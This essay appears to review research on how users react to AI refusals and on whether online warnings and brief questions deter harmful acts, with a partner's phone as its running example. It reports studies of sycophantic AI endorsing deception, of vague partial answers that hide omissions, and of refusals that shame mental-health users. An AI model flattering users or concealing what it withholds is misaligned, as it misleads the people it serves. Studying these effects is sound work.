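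Experiments on arguing with AI are consistent with this. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. Participants argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, because they considered it harder to persuade and so saw less point in arguing. Participants who were told that the AI could be persuaded argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage over a supposed human.

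Counter-arguing is half of reactance on Dillard and Shen's measure, so people may feel less reactance towards an assistant than studies of human persuaders suggest. Their reactance may increase once they learn that the assistant sometimes gives in. But Tomaino's participants were discussing opinions, while a user who has just been refused wants something from the assistant and so has a better reason to keep arguing.

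A refusal probably cannot be as final as a law, because it applies to one conversation with one system, while a speed limit applies to every driver in the city. Users who know that a reworded request sometimes works, or that another assistant is less strict, are in much the same position as Laurin's participants who thought the restriction might not take effect. Her team measured what people thought of a policy, which does not show whether a user who rationalises a refusal would leave the phone alone.

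A final refusal also has a drawback, because the person who has permission to open the phone needs a chance to say so. But an assistant that offers this chance also shows the controlling partner that it might reverse its refusal. Refusing to explain how to unlock the phone while staying willing to talk would reduce this conflict, since it leaves nothing to argue about regarding the lock. Nobody appears to have tested whether users respond better to this than to a refusal with conditions.

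### How people rate refusals

The first studies of how users take refusals compared different phrasings. In *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), Joel Wester and colleagues found that brief refusals frustrated people most and struck them as less useful, appropriate and relevant than more informative ones.

Zheng and colleagues built on this work by adding the vague partial answer to Wester's list of replies. They collected 3,840 ratings from their 480 role-playing participants. All the requests sounded harmless, and the researchers supplied either a harmless or a harmful motive. For example, when the request was how to recover deleted messages from a phone, participants with the harmless motive imagined rescuing family messages for a relative, while those with the harmful one imagined exposing someone else's private conversations.

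The published results give these average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Frustration | Disturbance | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Vague partial answer | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a related offer | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 4.6 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Flat refusal | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

A flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points over full help, and the vague answer raised it by 1.11. The study's statement that partial compliance cuts negative perceptions by more than half is based on these increases. Frustration itself was about a third lower with the vague answer than with the refusal (3.4 versus 5.2).

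The last column gives developers reason to be cautious about relying on such ratings. Participants rated the vague answer, which hid that anything was missing, slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason. They could not resent a restriction they hadn't noticed. According to the theory, reactance also requires a person to perceive a threat, so hiding the refusal can prevent it, but it also misleads the user.

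Motive made little difference to the ratings. They depended far more on whether the reply matched what participants thought it should have contained. However, participants judged this match at the same time as their satisfaction, and someone who is pleased with a reply will probably rate it highly on both, which makes the finding less informative.

In Zheng and colleagues' figures, flat refusals frustrated participants more when they imagined a harmless motive than a harmful one, although the paper concludes that participants with a harmful motive took refusals harder. One group had only its harmless requests refused and the other only its harmful ones, so the statistical model could not separate the effect of the motive from the effect of the group. Adding the model's terms together avoids this problem. Compared with a participant who had a harmless motive and received full help, frustration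 after a flat refusal was about 3.3 points higher with a harmless motive and about 2.8 points higher with a harmful one. Participants also judged a flat refusal about a point more ethically appropriate when they imagined a harmful motive.

This fits Brehm's first step. People who know their motives are bad may not feel entitled to help, and so have less freedom to lose. But the participants were only pretending to have bad motives, and a controlling partner may believe they have a right to see the messages.

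### Explanations and repeated refusals

An explanation lowered frustration in Zheng's study, but each participant saw only one refusal of each kind. Real users can get several in a row, especially if they keep rewording a request. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults an AI system's replies to 18 factual questions and varied how often it refused. One group saw no refusals. The other groups saw either two or four, with or without an explanation.

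Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were more frequent, explaining them raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals hardly changed with frequency, perhaps because it was already near the bottom of the scale.

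The explanation was always that the system had found too little or conflicting information. This placed the fault with the system or its sources, so participants had no reason to feel accused. An ethical explanation such as "that invades your partner's privacy" also implies that the request is wrong, and might make people angrier even when they hear it only once. Nahar and colleagues mention earlier research by Pasch, who found that users rated ethics-based refusals much lower than ordinary answers. The result for rare refusals therefore doesn't guarantee that a moral explanation would help, and the result for frequent refusals suggests that repeating any explanation would do little.

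Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They also judged the answers of a system that sometimes refused to be no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Nahar and colleagues found that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. The ambivalent user, who wants the uncertainty about the affair to end, may be in a similar frame of mind, although the researchers measured a lasting trait rather than a reaction to a crisis.

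### Refusals in conversations about mental health

People in these experiments had little at stake. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals at length. The researchers define a refusal as any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the user expects, including one that changes the subject.

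Several users had come to regard the chatbot as a friend and felt betrayed when it refused them. One, who had expected to be able to talk to it about anything, reacted with "how dare you?". This user had got the idea of the chatbot as a friend from newspaper articles and other people's accounts of wonderful conversations with it. In Brehm's terms, the user had come to believe in a freedom through those stories, and the refusal then removed it. The same refusal from a search engine would probably have upset them much less.

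Other reactions do not look like reactance. One woman felt ashamed when the chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. A man who mentioned that alcohol now made him tired got a reply about not giving medical advice, and began to wonder who was watching the conversation and what they would do with it. Someone who feels ashamed or watched may say less in future instead of rebelling. If an ambivalent user stops talking about the phone, the assistant loses the chance to help them think about opening it, even though it hasn't provoked them to do so.

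Interviewees disagreed with the participants in Zheng's study about soft refusals. The woman who had felt shame came to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least tell when she was being refused. She described soft refusals as camouflaged and thought they contaminated the voice that was supposed to support her. She thought new users might find them gentler, but that daily users learned to recognise them. A rating after a single exchange would not show this change.

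Users also wanted chatbots to ask what they meant before refusing. One suggested that the chatbot say what it thought he was asking for and check whether it had understood. This clarifying question would have solved his problem, because he had never wanted medical advice. Professionals made a similar point about a request for methamphetamine. A clinician would ask what the person was really seeking, since the reason might be as unexpected as a landlord who would accept the drug in place of rent.

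The survey results were less negative than the interviews. Users rated the refusals they read 3.64 on average, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and professionals rated them 4.07. Both groups together rated the short-term effects 3.49 and the long-term effects 4.07. So people thought a refusal would do some harm at first and little harm or good in the long term, although they were only predicting the long-term effects. Tang and colleagues drew most of their cases from news reports and online forums, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones.

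In the interviews, one man got angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right and wished he had listened sooner. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, yet still felt that nobody could help. A third went to Gemini, which would at least give some guidance. The first account resembles the rationalisation that Laurin's team described, and the third is a way of restoring the freedom to get help. These accounts show that a refusal can have very different results, but six volunteers can't show how common each result is.

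### When an assistant disagrees

An assistant can also challenge a user without refusing anything. *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (Gadget, 2026) carries the University of Michigan's account of a study of such challenges. The study, co-led by psychology doctoral student Atakan Atamer, was published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. In it, 482 American adults each considered one of three invented dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who has cheated. They made a choice, said how strongly they believed in it, and then read an AI's reply that either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it.

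The AI's agreement made people more confident in their choice. Its disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it made them see the AI as more machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and they were less interested in using it for similar conversations. Brehm expected turning against the source of the advice to be one way people restore a freedom. But it is also a sensible response to weak advice, and measuring confidence can't show which of the two is happening.

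On some subjects, people change their minds when an AI contradicts them. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 participants chose diagnoses for a series of cases and then received an AI's recommendation. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them and 1.2% of those in which it agreed. A diagnosis has a correct answer that the AI may know, but whether to forgive a partner depends on what the person values, and the AI has no obvious claim to know better about that. A refusal on moral grounds is closer to the question about forgiveness, so an assistant shouldn't expect users to accept its moral judgement as readily as they might accept its diagnosis. Counsellors have long had similar trouble when they confront clients directly.

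Agreement also causes problems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with an overly agreeable AI left people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. Participants still preferred the agreeable AI, according to Stanford (2026), the researchers' university.

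An assistant that told the ambivalent user "You deserve the truth, and anyone would want to look" might therefore get an excellent rating and make the intrusion more likely, even if it provided no method. Developers who choose refusals by asking users which they like best could end up rewarding this kind of reply.

### From irritation to action

The last premise of the backfire argument concerns what users do. These are the outcomes that researchers recorded in the studies of AI with the most direct bearing on it:

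| Study | What participants encountered | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | A chatbot that corrected an imagined plan | Anger, sense of threat, stated intentions |
| Zheng and colleagues | Refusals of requests with an imagined motive | Ratings given straight after each reply |
| Nahar and colleagues | Refusals of factual questions | Satisfaction and opinion of the system |
| Tang and colleagues | Refusals that they remembered or read about | Feelings, and users' own accounts of what they did next |
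| The Michigan study | An AI that agreed or disagreed about a dilemma | Confidence, opinion of the AI, interest in using it again |
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that endorsed their side of a conflict | Willingness to take responsibility and make amends |

None of these researchers observed whether someone who had been refused went on to commit a harmful act. Only Tang's team has any information about later behaviour, and it consists of a few people's memories, with no comparison group. Participants who switched diagnoses made real choices, but within an experiment and about invented patients. Behaviour is better documented outside research on AI. In many of the "but you are free" experiments, researchers counted people who actually gave money or time, and researchers have also observed warnings attracting people to the things they warn about. But giving less when a stranger sounds pushy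 is declining a favour, which is very different from breaking into a phone because a chatbot refused a request.

Intentions are a doubtful substitute for observed behaviour. Cox and colleagues chose not to measure intentions on a numerical scale, partly because what people say about an imagined situation may differ from what they would do. For example, someone who says they would stay up late to defy an algorithm may go to bed anyway, and someone who says they would eat salad may order a burger.

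*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) did record behaviour that carried a reward. Participants preferred advice from an AI to advice from a person, but neither changed what they did. The experiment didn't test refusals, so it can't show how people act after one. If refusals work similarly, an irritated user is no more likely to open the phone than a contented one, and a politer refusal would improve the conversation without protecting the partner.

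## Warnings and whether they stop people

Researchers have counted how many people carry on after seeing an online warning, which those who study refusals have not done. Much of this work concerns people looking for child sexual abuse material, or for legal pornography that comes close to it. Someone who suspects a partner of an affair is in a very different position, so the size of an effect may not carry over. But the studies do show whether a short on-screen warning can stop people who were about to do something.

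### How a warning could work

If an assistant tells the sender of the phone message that opening the phone may be illegal and that the partner may find out, the warning could most obviously work through fear of being caught. Such fear is central to situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to stop offences by changing the setting where they happen, for instance by making an offence look riskier. The threat has to be believable. In a 2011 doctoral thesis, Zaikina-Montgomery found that adolescents thought a warning that police might be called was less effective than adults did, perhaps because the adolescents knew enough about technology to doubt it. The sender would probably find discovery by the partner a more believable threat than arrest.

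A warning could also give the person new information. Some people may never have thought of looking through a partner's phone as a crime, or as something that would hurt the partner. A warning can't work this way if they already know.

The third possibility is a loss of anonymity. When a warning appears right after a search, the person learns that something has noticed the search, even if the warning mentions no penalty. An assistant's warning probably has less of this effect, because the user has just told the assistant what they want to do.

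Finally, the interruption itself might be enough to stop people. Closing a pop-up takes a moment and a decision, and an impulse may pass in that time. If so, the warning's wording hardly matters. To find out, researchers would need to show some people a pop-up with no warning in it.

### Three trials with a fake website

Jeremy Prichard, who teaches criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues have run three randomised trials using honeypots, websites set up as bait to let researchers observe visitors' behaviour. For the first two, they built GetFit, a working fitness site promoted to young Australian men. Among its real adverts was a fake one for a pornography site. When a visitor clicked on it, software randomly sent him either straight to the site's landing page or to a full-screen warning first. The landing page had buttons for entering and leaving, and anyone who clicked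 "enter" saw a message about routine maintenance. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers.

*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reported the first trial, which used an advert for "barely legal" pornography, whose performers are adults who look younger, as a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives the wording of the four warnings. All of them began by saying that the women on the site were just above the legal age but might look younger. One added that police might obtain IP addresses, which identify internet connections, to track users. Another said that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. The other two cited health professionals,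 one for the belief that the material might lead users to become aroused by children, and the other for the belief that the people shown might suffer long-term distress.

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) described the second trial in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*. This time the advert promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning, endorsed by the regulator eSafety, said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 was a crime. Some visitors saw only the text, while others also saw a nine-second animation of a man uploading a picture and being arrested.

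The third trial returned to "barely legal" pornography. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) compared a deterrent message with messages that pointed towards therapeutic help. This trial is the closest thing to a randomised comparison of threats and support.

| Trial | What visitors saw | Visitors | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
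| First (419 visitors) | No warning | 100 | 73% |
| | Police may track users | 81 | 51% |
| | Possible illegality and arrest | 99 | 48% |
| | Harm to viewers or to those shown | 139 | Up to 62% |
| Image sharing (528 visitors) | No warning | 102 | 60% |
| | Legal warning, text only | 177 | 43% |
| | Legal warning with animation | 249 | 38% |
| Threat and support (474 visitors) | No warning | 100 | About 73% |
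| | Deterrent message with picture | 117 | 35% |
| | Therapeutic message, text only | 120 | 40% |
| | Therapeutic message with picture | 137 | 47% |

The separate percentages for the third trial come from its published odds ratios. Compared with no warning, the odds of staying out were 5.02 times as high after the deterrent message, 4.06 times after the therapeutic text and 3.05 times after the therapeutic message with a picture.

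These effects are large for such short messages. Every group that saw a warning had a smaller share of people who tried to enter than the group that saw none. In the first trial, the odds of staying out were 2.64 times as high after the message about tracking and 2.99 times as high after the one about illegality. The messages about harm had smaller effects. After the weaker of them, 62% still tried to enter, compared with 73% of those who saw no warning, and the groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

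### Threat, support or a pause

The third trial suggests that a warning can work without a threat. Both therapeutic messages clearly worked better than no warning. The fairest comparison with the deterrent is between the two messages that had pictures, where 47% tried to enter after the therapeutic message and 35% after the deterrent one. In groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about six times in a hundred, so the threat may have worked better, but the trial isn't conclusive. An offer of help can also frighten people, because a man who clicks on an advert and sees a message about therapy may conclude that somebody has noticed him.

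The first and third trials may also be less independent than they look. Their unwarned groups were the same size and behaved alike, so the researchers may have used one group for both. If they did, an unusually keen set of unwarned visitors would have made all the warnings in both trials look more effective.

None of the three trials included a pop-up without a warning, so their results can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the pause. Visitors who saw a warning also had two chances to leave, at the warning and at the landing page, while the others had only one. In the image-sharing trial, 79 of the 177 visitors who saw the text warning left at that point. Of the 98 who went on to the landing page, 78% clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned visitors who reached it. The warning seems to have turned away the less committed visitors early, leaving a group that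 was keener on average. This would be expected if warnings deter ambivalent people but have little effect on determined ones, although nobody measured how determined the visitors were.

The visitors also had little reason to continue. They had clicked on an advert while reading about fitness, and could leave without giving up anything they had planned. In the image-sharing trial, Prichard and colleagues could not tell who had a picture ready to upload and who was only curious about the site. They suspect that the warning raised a general worry about whether the site was legal, even among men who did not intend to share anything. Someone who suspects their partner of an affair has a much stronger motive, and a warning may do less to stop them.

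The trials are still relevant to an assistant's reply because the warnings did not block visitors. Between 35% and 62% of those who saw a warning still tried to enter. CrimeSolutions rates the warnings "Effective", which is fair for a website whose alternative was to show no message, but an assistant has to compare a warning with a refusal.

### Warnings on search engines

Search engines usually combine warnings with a refusal. Google filters the results of searches for child abuse material and has shown a message above them since 2013. The message mainly told people how to report illegal material until February 2025, when Google changed it in several countries. The new version kept the statement about the law, said more about harm and consequences, and put confidential help first.

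In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how often people searched for such material again in the same session. Several of the researchers work for Google. Because the company had changed the message for everyone in a country at once, they compared the trend in nine countries that got the new message with the trend in five that had never had a message. Repeat searches fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the trend in the comparison countries. When the researchers included only European countries, the fall was 5.6 points.

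This effect is smaller than in the honeypot trials, but it is the improvement of one warning over another, which those trials didn't measure. It is also less certain. The researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change, and partway through the study the arrest of a former Danish politician led many curious people to search Google in one of the comparison countries. The new message differed from the old in wording, layout and links, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

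People clicked a helpline button in only 0.73% of sessions. In the United Kingdom, where the old message already had such a button, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. Helplines also recorded more visitors, from about one extra a day in Ireland to 33 in the United Kingdom and 58 in Germany, though the German figure is imprecise.

A study on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through software that hides their identity, tested wording more rigorously. Ahmia, a dark-web search engine, blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 terms and shows a link to an anonymous self-help programme instead. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight messages with a neutral description of the programme. On seven days, Ahmia chose one of the nine at random for each of the 162,873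 warnings that blocked searches triggered.

Users who saw the neutral description clicked on a help link 12.2% of the time. All eight messages did better. The most effective one said that searching for such images adds to the harm that children suffer, and it raised the odds of a click by 76%, to a rate of roughly 20%. The messages about the law and about how easy it is to get help had click rates in between. Since Ahmia's users know that the police can't easily trace them, fear of being caught is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

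The least successful messages began with the question "How is searching for child sexual abuse imagery affecting you?" One version then told the reader to think about the shame, guilt and anxiety that searching was likely to cause, and the other said that getting help could take those feelings away. The weaker version raised the odds of a click by only 12%. This shows that opening with a question doesn't guarantee more clicks than a plain statement about the victims, but it is a poor test of reflective questions, because the messages supplied their own answers and gave people no chance to reply. In earlier research, people who ranked possible warnings expected messages about distress and self-control to be best at getting people to seek help, but the clicks on Ahmia did not match that expectation.

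More people clicked for help, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues found no detectable fall in the share of searches that triggered a warning. Their estimate is imprecise, ranging from a fall of about a quarter to a small rise. Such searches on Ahmia had already dropped by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, and the researchers suggest that earlier measures there may have left less room for improvement. The layout also affected how often people clicked. Before the campaign, when the help link appeared alongside other panels, the click rate was 8.7%. On the new, simpler page, even the neutral description had a higher rate.

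### The reThink chatbot

All these warnings were fixed text. In Britain, the pornography site Pornhub added a chatbot to its warning. From early 2021, anyone whose search contained a term associated with child abuse material saw a warning that directed them to Stop It Now, a service that offers anonymous counselling. In March 2022, a chatbot called reThink began to appear beside the warning. It offered buttons that led to prepared information about Stop It Now, and people could also type to it, but it did not generate its own replies.

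Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) evaluated the project in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*. Between March 2022 and August 2023 the chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times. Users asked it for more information about Stop It Now 1,656 times (about six per 10,000 appearances) and clicked through to the service's website 490 times (fewer than two per 10,000). The helpline identified about 68 calls and chats, from at least 46 people, that the project had probably prompted.

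Some callers were panicking that the police would come for them, some wanted technical help to remove the warning, and some were wasting the staff's time. Others asked for counselling or guidance, a few of them more than once. Even a small number of these requests for help may be worthwhile for a service that tries to prevent child abuse, since showing the chatbot took few resources.

Searches for child abuse material also fell over the period, and supporters of the project stress this finding. The Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that helped to develop the chatbot, states in its summary, *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, that reThink led to the decrease. Scanlan and colleagues wrote more cautiously that other factors could have contributed.

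The best evidence for the chatbot is that searches triggered the warning more often after Pornhub turned the chatbot off, as one would expect if it had been helping. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, about 101 in every 100,000 searches triggered it. In July 2022, with the chatbot running as well, the figure was 80. In July 2023, with the chatbot off and the warning still in place, it was 88.

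But these are three months from three different years. No users saw the warning alone while others saw both the warning and the chatbot, so anything else that changed between those months could explain the difference. For example, Pornhub rewrote the warning twice in the two months before July 2023. When the chatbot came back that August, the share of searches that triggered a warning was no different from its level before the chatbot existed, although August provided only four weeks of data. The researchers also had no figures from before the first warning, so they couldn't measure the combined effect of the warning and the chatbot.

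Even if the chatbot did reduce searches, the conversation may have contributed little. Almost everyone who saw the chatbot ignored it, and about 80% of those who responded used only the buttons. Its appearance alone could have worked as a second, more noticeable warning. To find out whether the conversation had an effect, researchers would need to show some users the chatbot and others an equally noticeable box that doesn't reply.

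Scanlan and colleagues looked at 132 exchanges and judged that the chatbot had mishandled half of those in which people typed. Several users swore at it or insisted that they had done nothing wrong, which looks like the reactance that a refusal can produce. One asked why they were attracted to young girls. A counsellor might have used that question to start a conversation, but the chatbot had not been built to discuss it. The evaluation therefore shows little about what a capable AI assistant could achieve in the same place.

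In almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the person triggered only one. The warning may have stopped these people, but without a comparison group nobody knows how many would have searched only once anyway. The project's effect also faded, as requests for information fell faster than the number of times the chatbot appeared, possibly because the same people kept seeing the same message.

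### Warnings against cybercrime

Police have used similar messages to deter people from paying for attacks on computers. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier and colleagues studied "booters", services that knock a website or an internet connection offline for a small fee. From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling young people who looked for booters that using one was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. A message that reaches people as they search may therefore deter them more effectively than news of somebody else's punishment.

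The adverts ran across the whole of Britain, so America is only a rough guide to what would have happened without them. The attack data also record where the targets were, not where the customers lived. Asier Moneva, Rutger Leukfeldt and Wouter Klijnsoon studied warning banners more directly in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (2022). The title refers to another situational crime prevention technique, reminding people that an act is wrong at the moment when they could commit it. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that people were not randomly assigned to banners, so other differences between the groups could account for part of any result.

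Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial, published in 2017, on computers that researchers had set up for hackers to break into. Alexander Testa and colleagues showed some of the intruders a warning. Intruders with limited control over the machine became less likely to enter commands, but those who had gained full administrative control carried on regardless. Full control may be a sign of greater skill or commitment. If so, the result fits the image-sharing trial, where those who got past the warning were keener than average.

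### When a warning attracts

A warning can also make something more appealing. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels on violent television programmes increased people's interest in them. This result fits the "forbidden fruit" prediction, suggested by the theory of reactance, that a warning makes people want to watch a programme. The competing "tainted fruit" prediction was that a warning would put them off.

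This did not happen in the honeypot trials, where every warning reduced the share of visitors who tried to enter. The content of the warnings may explain the difference. Some viewers want the violence that a film label warns about, and they face no penalty for watching. A warning about arrest raises the prospect of a penalty without making the site sound more exciting.

A warning against reading a partner's phone could make the user more eager to read it. "You may find messages that upset you" suggests to a suspicious person that there is something to find. "Your partner may never trust you again" describes a consequence without making the contents of the phone more tempting. Nobody has compared the two warnings, and either might fail with a user who is already convinced that the partner is having an affair.

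### What a click leaves out

The studies of warnings record only a small part of people's behaviour. The honeypot trials recorded clicks on one landing page. A man who left may have gone back to reading about fitness or looked for similar pornography elsewhere, and the data would be the same. Umbach and colleagues point out that a user who gives up after seeing Google's message looks the same in the logs as one who switches to a Tor browser to search the dark web. A warning that only moved people elsewhere would appear to succeed but change nothing, or make things worse if the new place were harder to police.

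The studies also don't show whether people came back. Umbach and colleagues followed a single session, and Ahmia keeps no record linking one visit to the next. A click on a help link shows only that somebody opened the page, and they may have closed it at once.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap by asking people how they responded to warnings. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) includes a survey of more than 6,000 people who were searching for child abuse material. Among those who had seen a warning before, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The second figure combines two very different outcomes, and these people were all searching again when they took part.

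Interviews with offenders are less encouraging. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports that most participants had never seen a warning online, and that those who had seen one closed the page or carried on. But the police had eventually arrested these participants. People who stopped for good after reading a warning would have been much less likely to end up in either study.

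An AI company whose users sign in could learn more about the effect of warnings than a company running a search engine without accounts, because it can see whether someone who closed the conversation after a warning returns the next day with the same request in different words. It still wouldn't know whether that person went on to do what they had asked about, such as opening someone else's phone.

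## Whether a single question changes behaviour

An assistant may get only one reply before the user leaves. Counsellors ask questions throughout one or more sessions, so results from counselling can't show what a single question does. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested much briefer questioning, usually by asking people whether they expect to do something and then checking whether they do it.

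### The question-behaviour effect

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would volunteer three hours to the American Cancer Society, and 48% said they would. When people were later asked to volunteer, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. Asking people about an act changes how likely they are to do it, which researchers call the question-behaviour effect.

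Researchers have proposed several explanations. A question may bring someone's existing attitude to mind, so that they act on it more readily. It may make them notice a gap between what they think they should do and what they have done before, causing discomfort that they relieve by behaving better. Or they may imagine the act in order to answer, which makes it seem easier or more likely later on. Noticing the gap should discourage someone who is thinking of checking a partner's phone, but imagining the act might encourage them. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence in *The question-behaviour effect* and found strong support for none of these explanations.

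People can answer most of the questions in this research without reflection. For example, they can answer "How likely are you to floss your teeth in the next week?" by choosing a number on a scale, without examining their aims. Earlier experiments by two of the field's researchers suggested that the effect of such questions is mainly automatic and doesn't depend on deliberation. The research is therefore good evidence about whether a brief question can change behaviour, but only indirect evidence about whether thinking does.

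### How large the effect is

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests on health, shopping, charity and other behaviour. A review by Angela Rodrigues and others, published the same year, included only randomised trials on health and found a much smaller effect. In a commentary on the two reviews, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) suggested that Wood's team found a larger effect partly because they included non-randomised studies. Wilding's team then pooled 94 tests, including some that asked about past behaviour or satisfaction. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) added ten newer trials to the Rodrigues review.

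| Review | Tests pooled | Overall effect (SMD) | Stricter estimate | Undesirable acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116, randomised or not | 0.24 | 0.15 after allowing for unpublished tests | −0.05 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomised trials on health | 0.09 | None comparable | 0.004 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94, randomised or not | 0.14 | 0.08 after allowing for unpublished tests | −0.07 |
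| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised trials on health | 0.06 | −0.02 in preregistered trials | Not pooled |

A positive figure means that people generally did more of what the question was about, and a negative figure means that they did less.

All four teams found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish the tests that worked but not the others. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results had not been published. From this imbalance, Wood's team estimated that 18 tests were missing and Wilding's team estimated 20. Both teams then recalculated the effect as if those tests had been published.

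Preregistration is a better safeguard, because researchers who record their plans publicly in advance can't quietly drop a failed comparison. Only six of the trials that Miles and colleagues pooled were preregistered, but together they had 59,053 participants and showed no effect. The other 37 had an average effect of 0.09. These results don't quite settle whether asking questions changes behaviour, because the effect was still 0.07 in the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias. Two thirds of the participants in the preregistered trials also came from a single trial, on bowel cancer screening. It sent its questionnaire by post, so its result may understate the effect of answering questions if many people threw the questionnaire away.

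Seven studies allowed Wilding and colleagues to compare the effect among people who completed the questions (0.42) with the effect among everyone who had been due to receive them (0.08). People who fill in questionnaires may already be more conscientious, so the larger figure probably exaggerates the effect of answering. A similar problem arises with an assistant's question, because a user can read it and ignore it.

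Suppose again that 40 of 100 people in a control group open the partner's phone. An effect of 0.15 in the right direction would lower the number to about 34, and an effect of 0.06 to about 37. Both calculations assume that a question discourages a tempting act as strongly as it encourages flossing or giving blood, but the last column of the table gives little reason to believe that.

The effect is also stronger in conditions unlike those of a chat with an assistant. Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 elsewhere, and of 0.31 among students and 0.12 among other people. The effect was weaker for difficult acts and faded with time. In Wilding's review, the average effect was 0.23 for questions answered face to face and 0.10 for those answered on a computer.

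The wording may matter too. In Wood's review, asking people to predict what they would do had an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for asking what they intended to do, though the difference could be due to chance. Studies that also asked people how much they would regret acting or failing to act had an average effect of only 0.08. This is discouraging, because an assistant might well ask an ambivalent user "Would you regret looking?" But the studies with regret questions also differed from the rest in other ways, such as relying less on predictions, and individual trials that added a regret question have had mixed results. Both teams of reviewers suggest that people may sometimes take such a question as pressure and respond with reactance.

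### When asking encourages the act

An average effect close to zero for undesirable acts could mean that questions do nothing, or that they discourage some people and encourage others. Patti Williams, Lauren Block and Gavan Fitzsimons raised the second possibility in a 2006 paper on students and illegal drugs. Students who had predicted how likely they were to use drugs went on to report more drug use than students who had not. The researchers warned that asking about vices could increase them.

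Schneider, Tahk and Krosnick (2007), in *Reconsidering the impact of behavior prediction questions on illegal drug use*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Most of the students had reported no drug use and a few had reported a great deal, so a handful of people could determine the average. With methods suited to such skewed data, the increase was no longer statistically significant. Williams and her co-authors replied with several replications and stood by their warning.

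Later evidence gives that warning some support, at least for snacks. In *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues tested 302 people in the laboratory and measured directly how much they ate. Questions about eating unhealthy snacks led people to eat more of them. But *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* describes a trial with 1,534 people in which questioning increased healthy habits and reduced risky ones, according to what participants reported four weeks later. One version of the questionnaire came with a message urging people to form healthy intentions, so the effect can't be attributed to the questions alone.

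A user who wants to look through a partner's phone is perhaps more like someone looking at a snack than someone thinking about flossing, because the act is tempting, easy to imagine and quickly done. Asking "How likely are you to look through the phone tonight?" encourages the user to picture doing it. Asking "What do you hope that looking would settle for you?" does too, but it also draws attention to what the user really wants. Nobody has tested either question on someone in this position.

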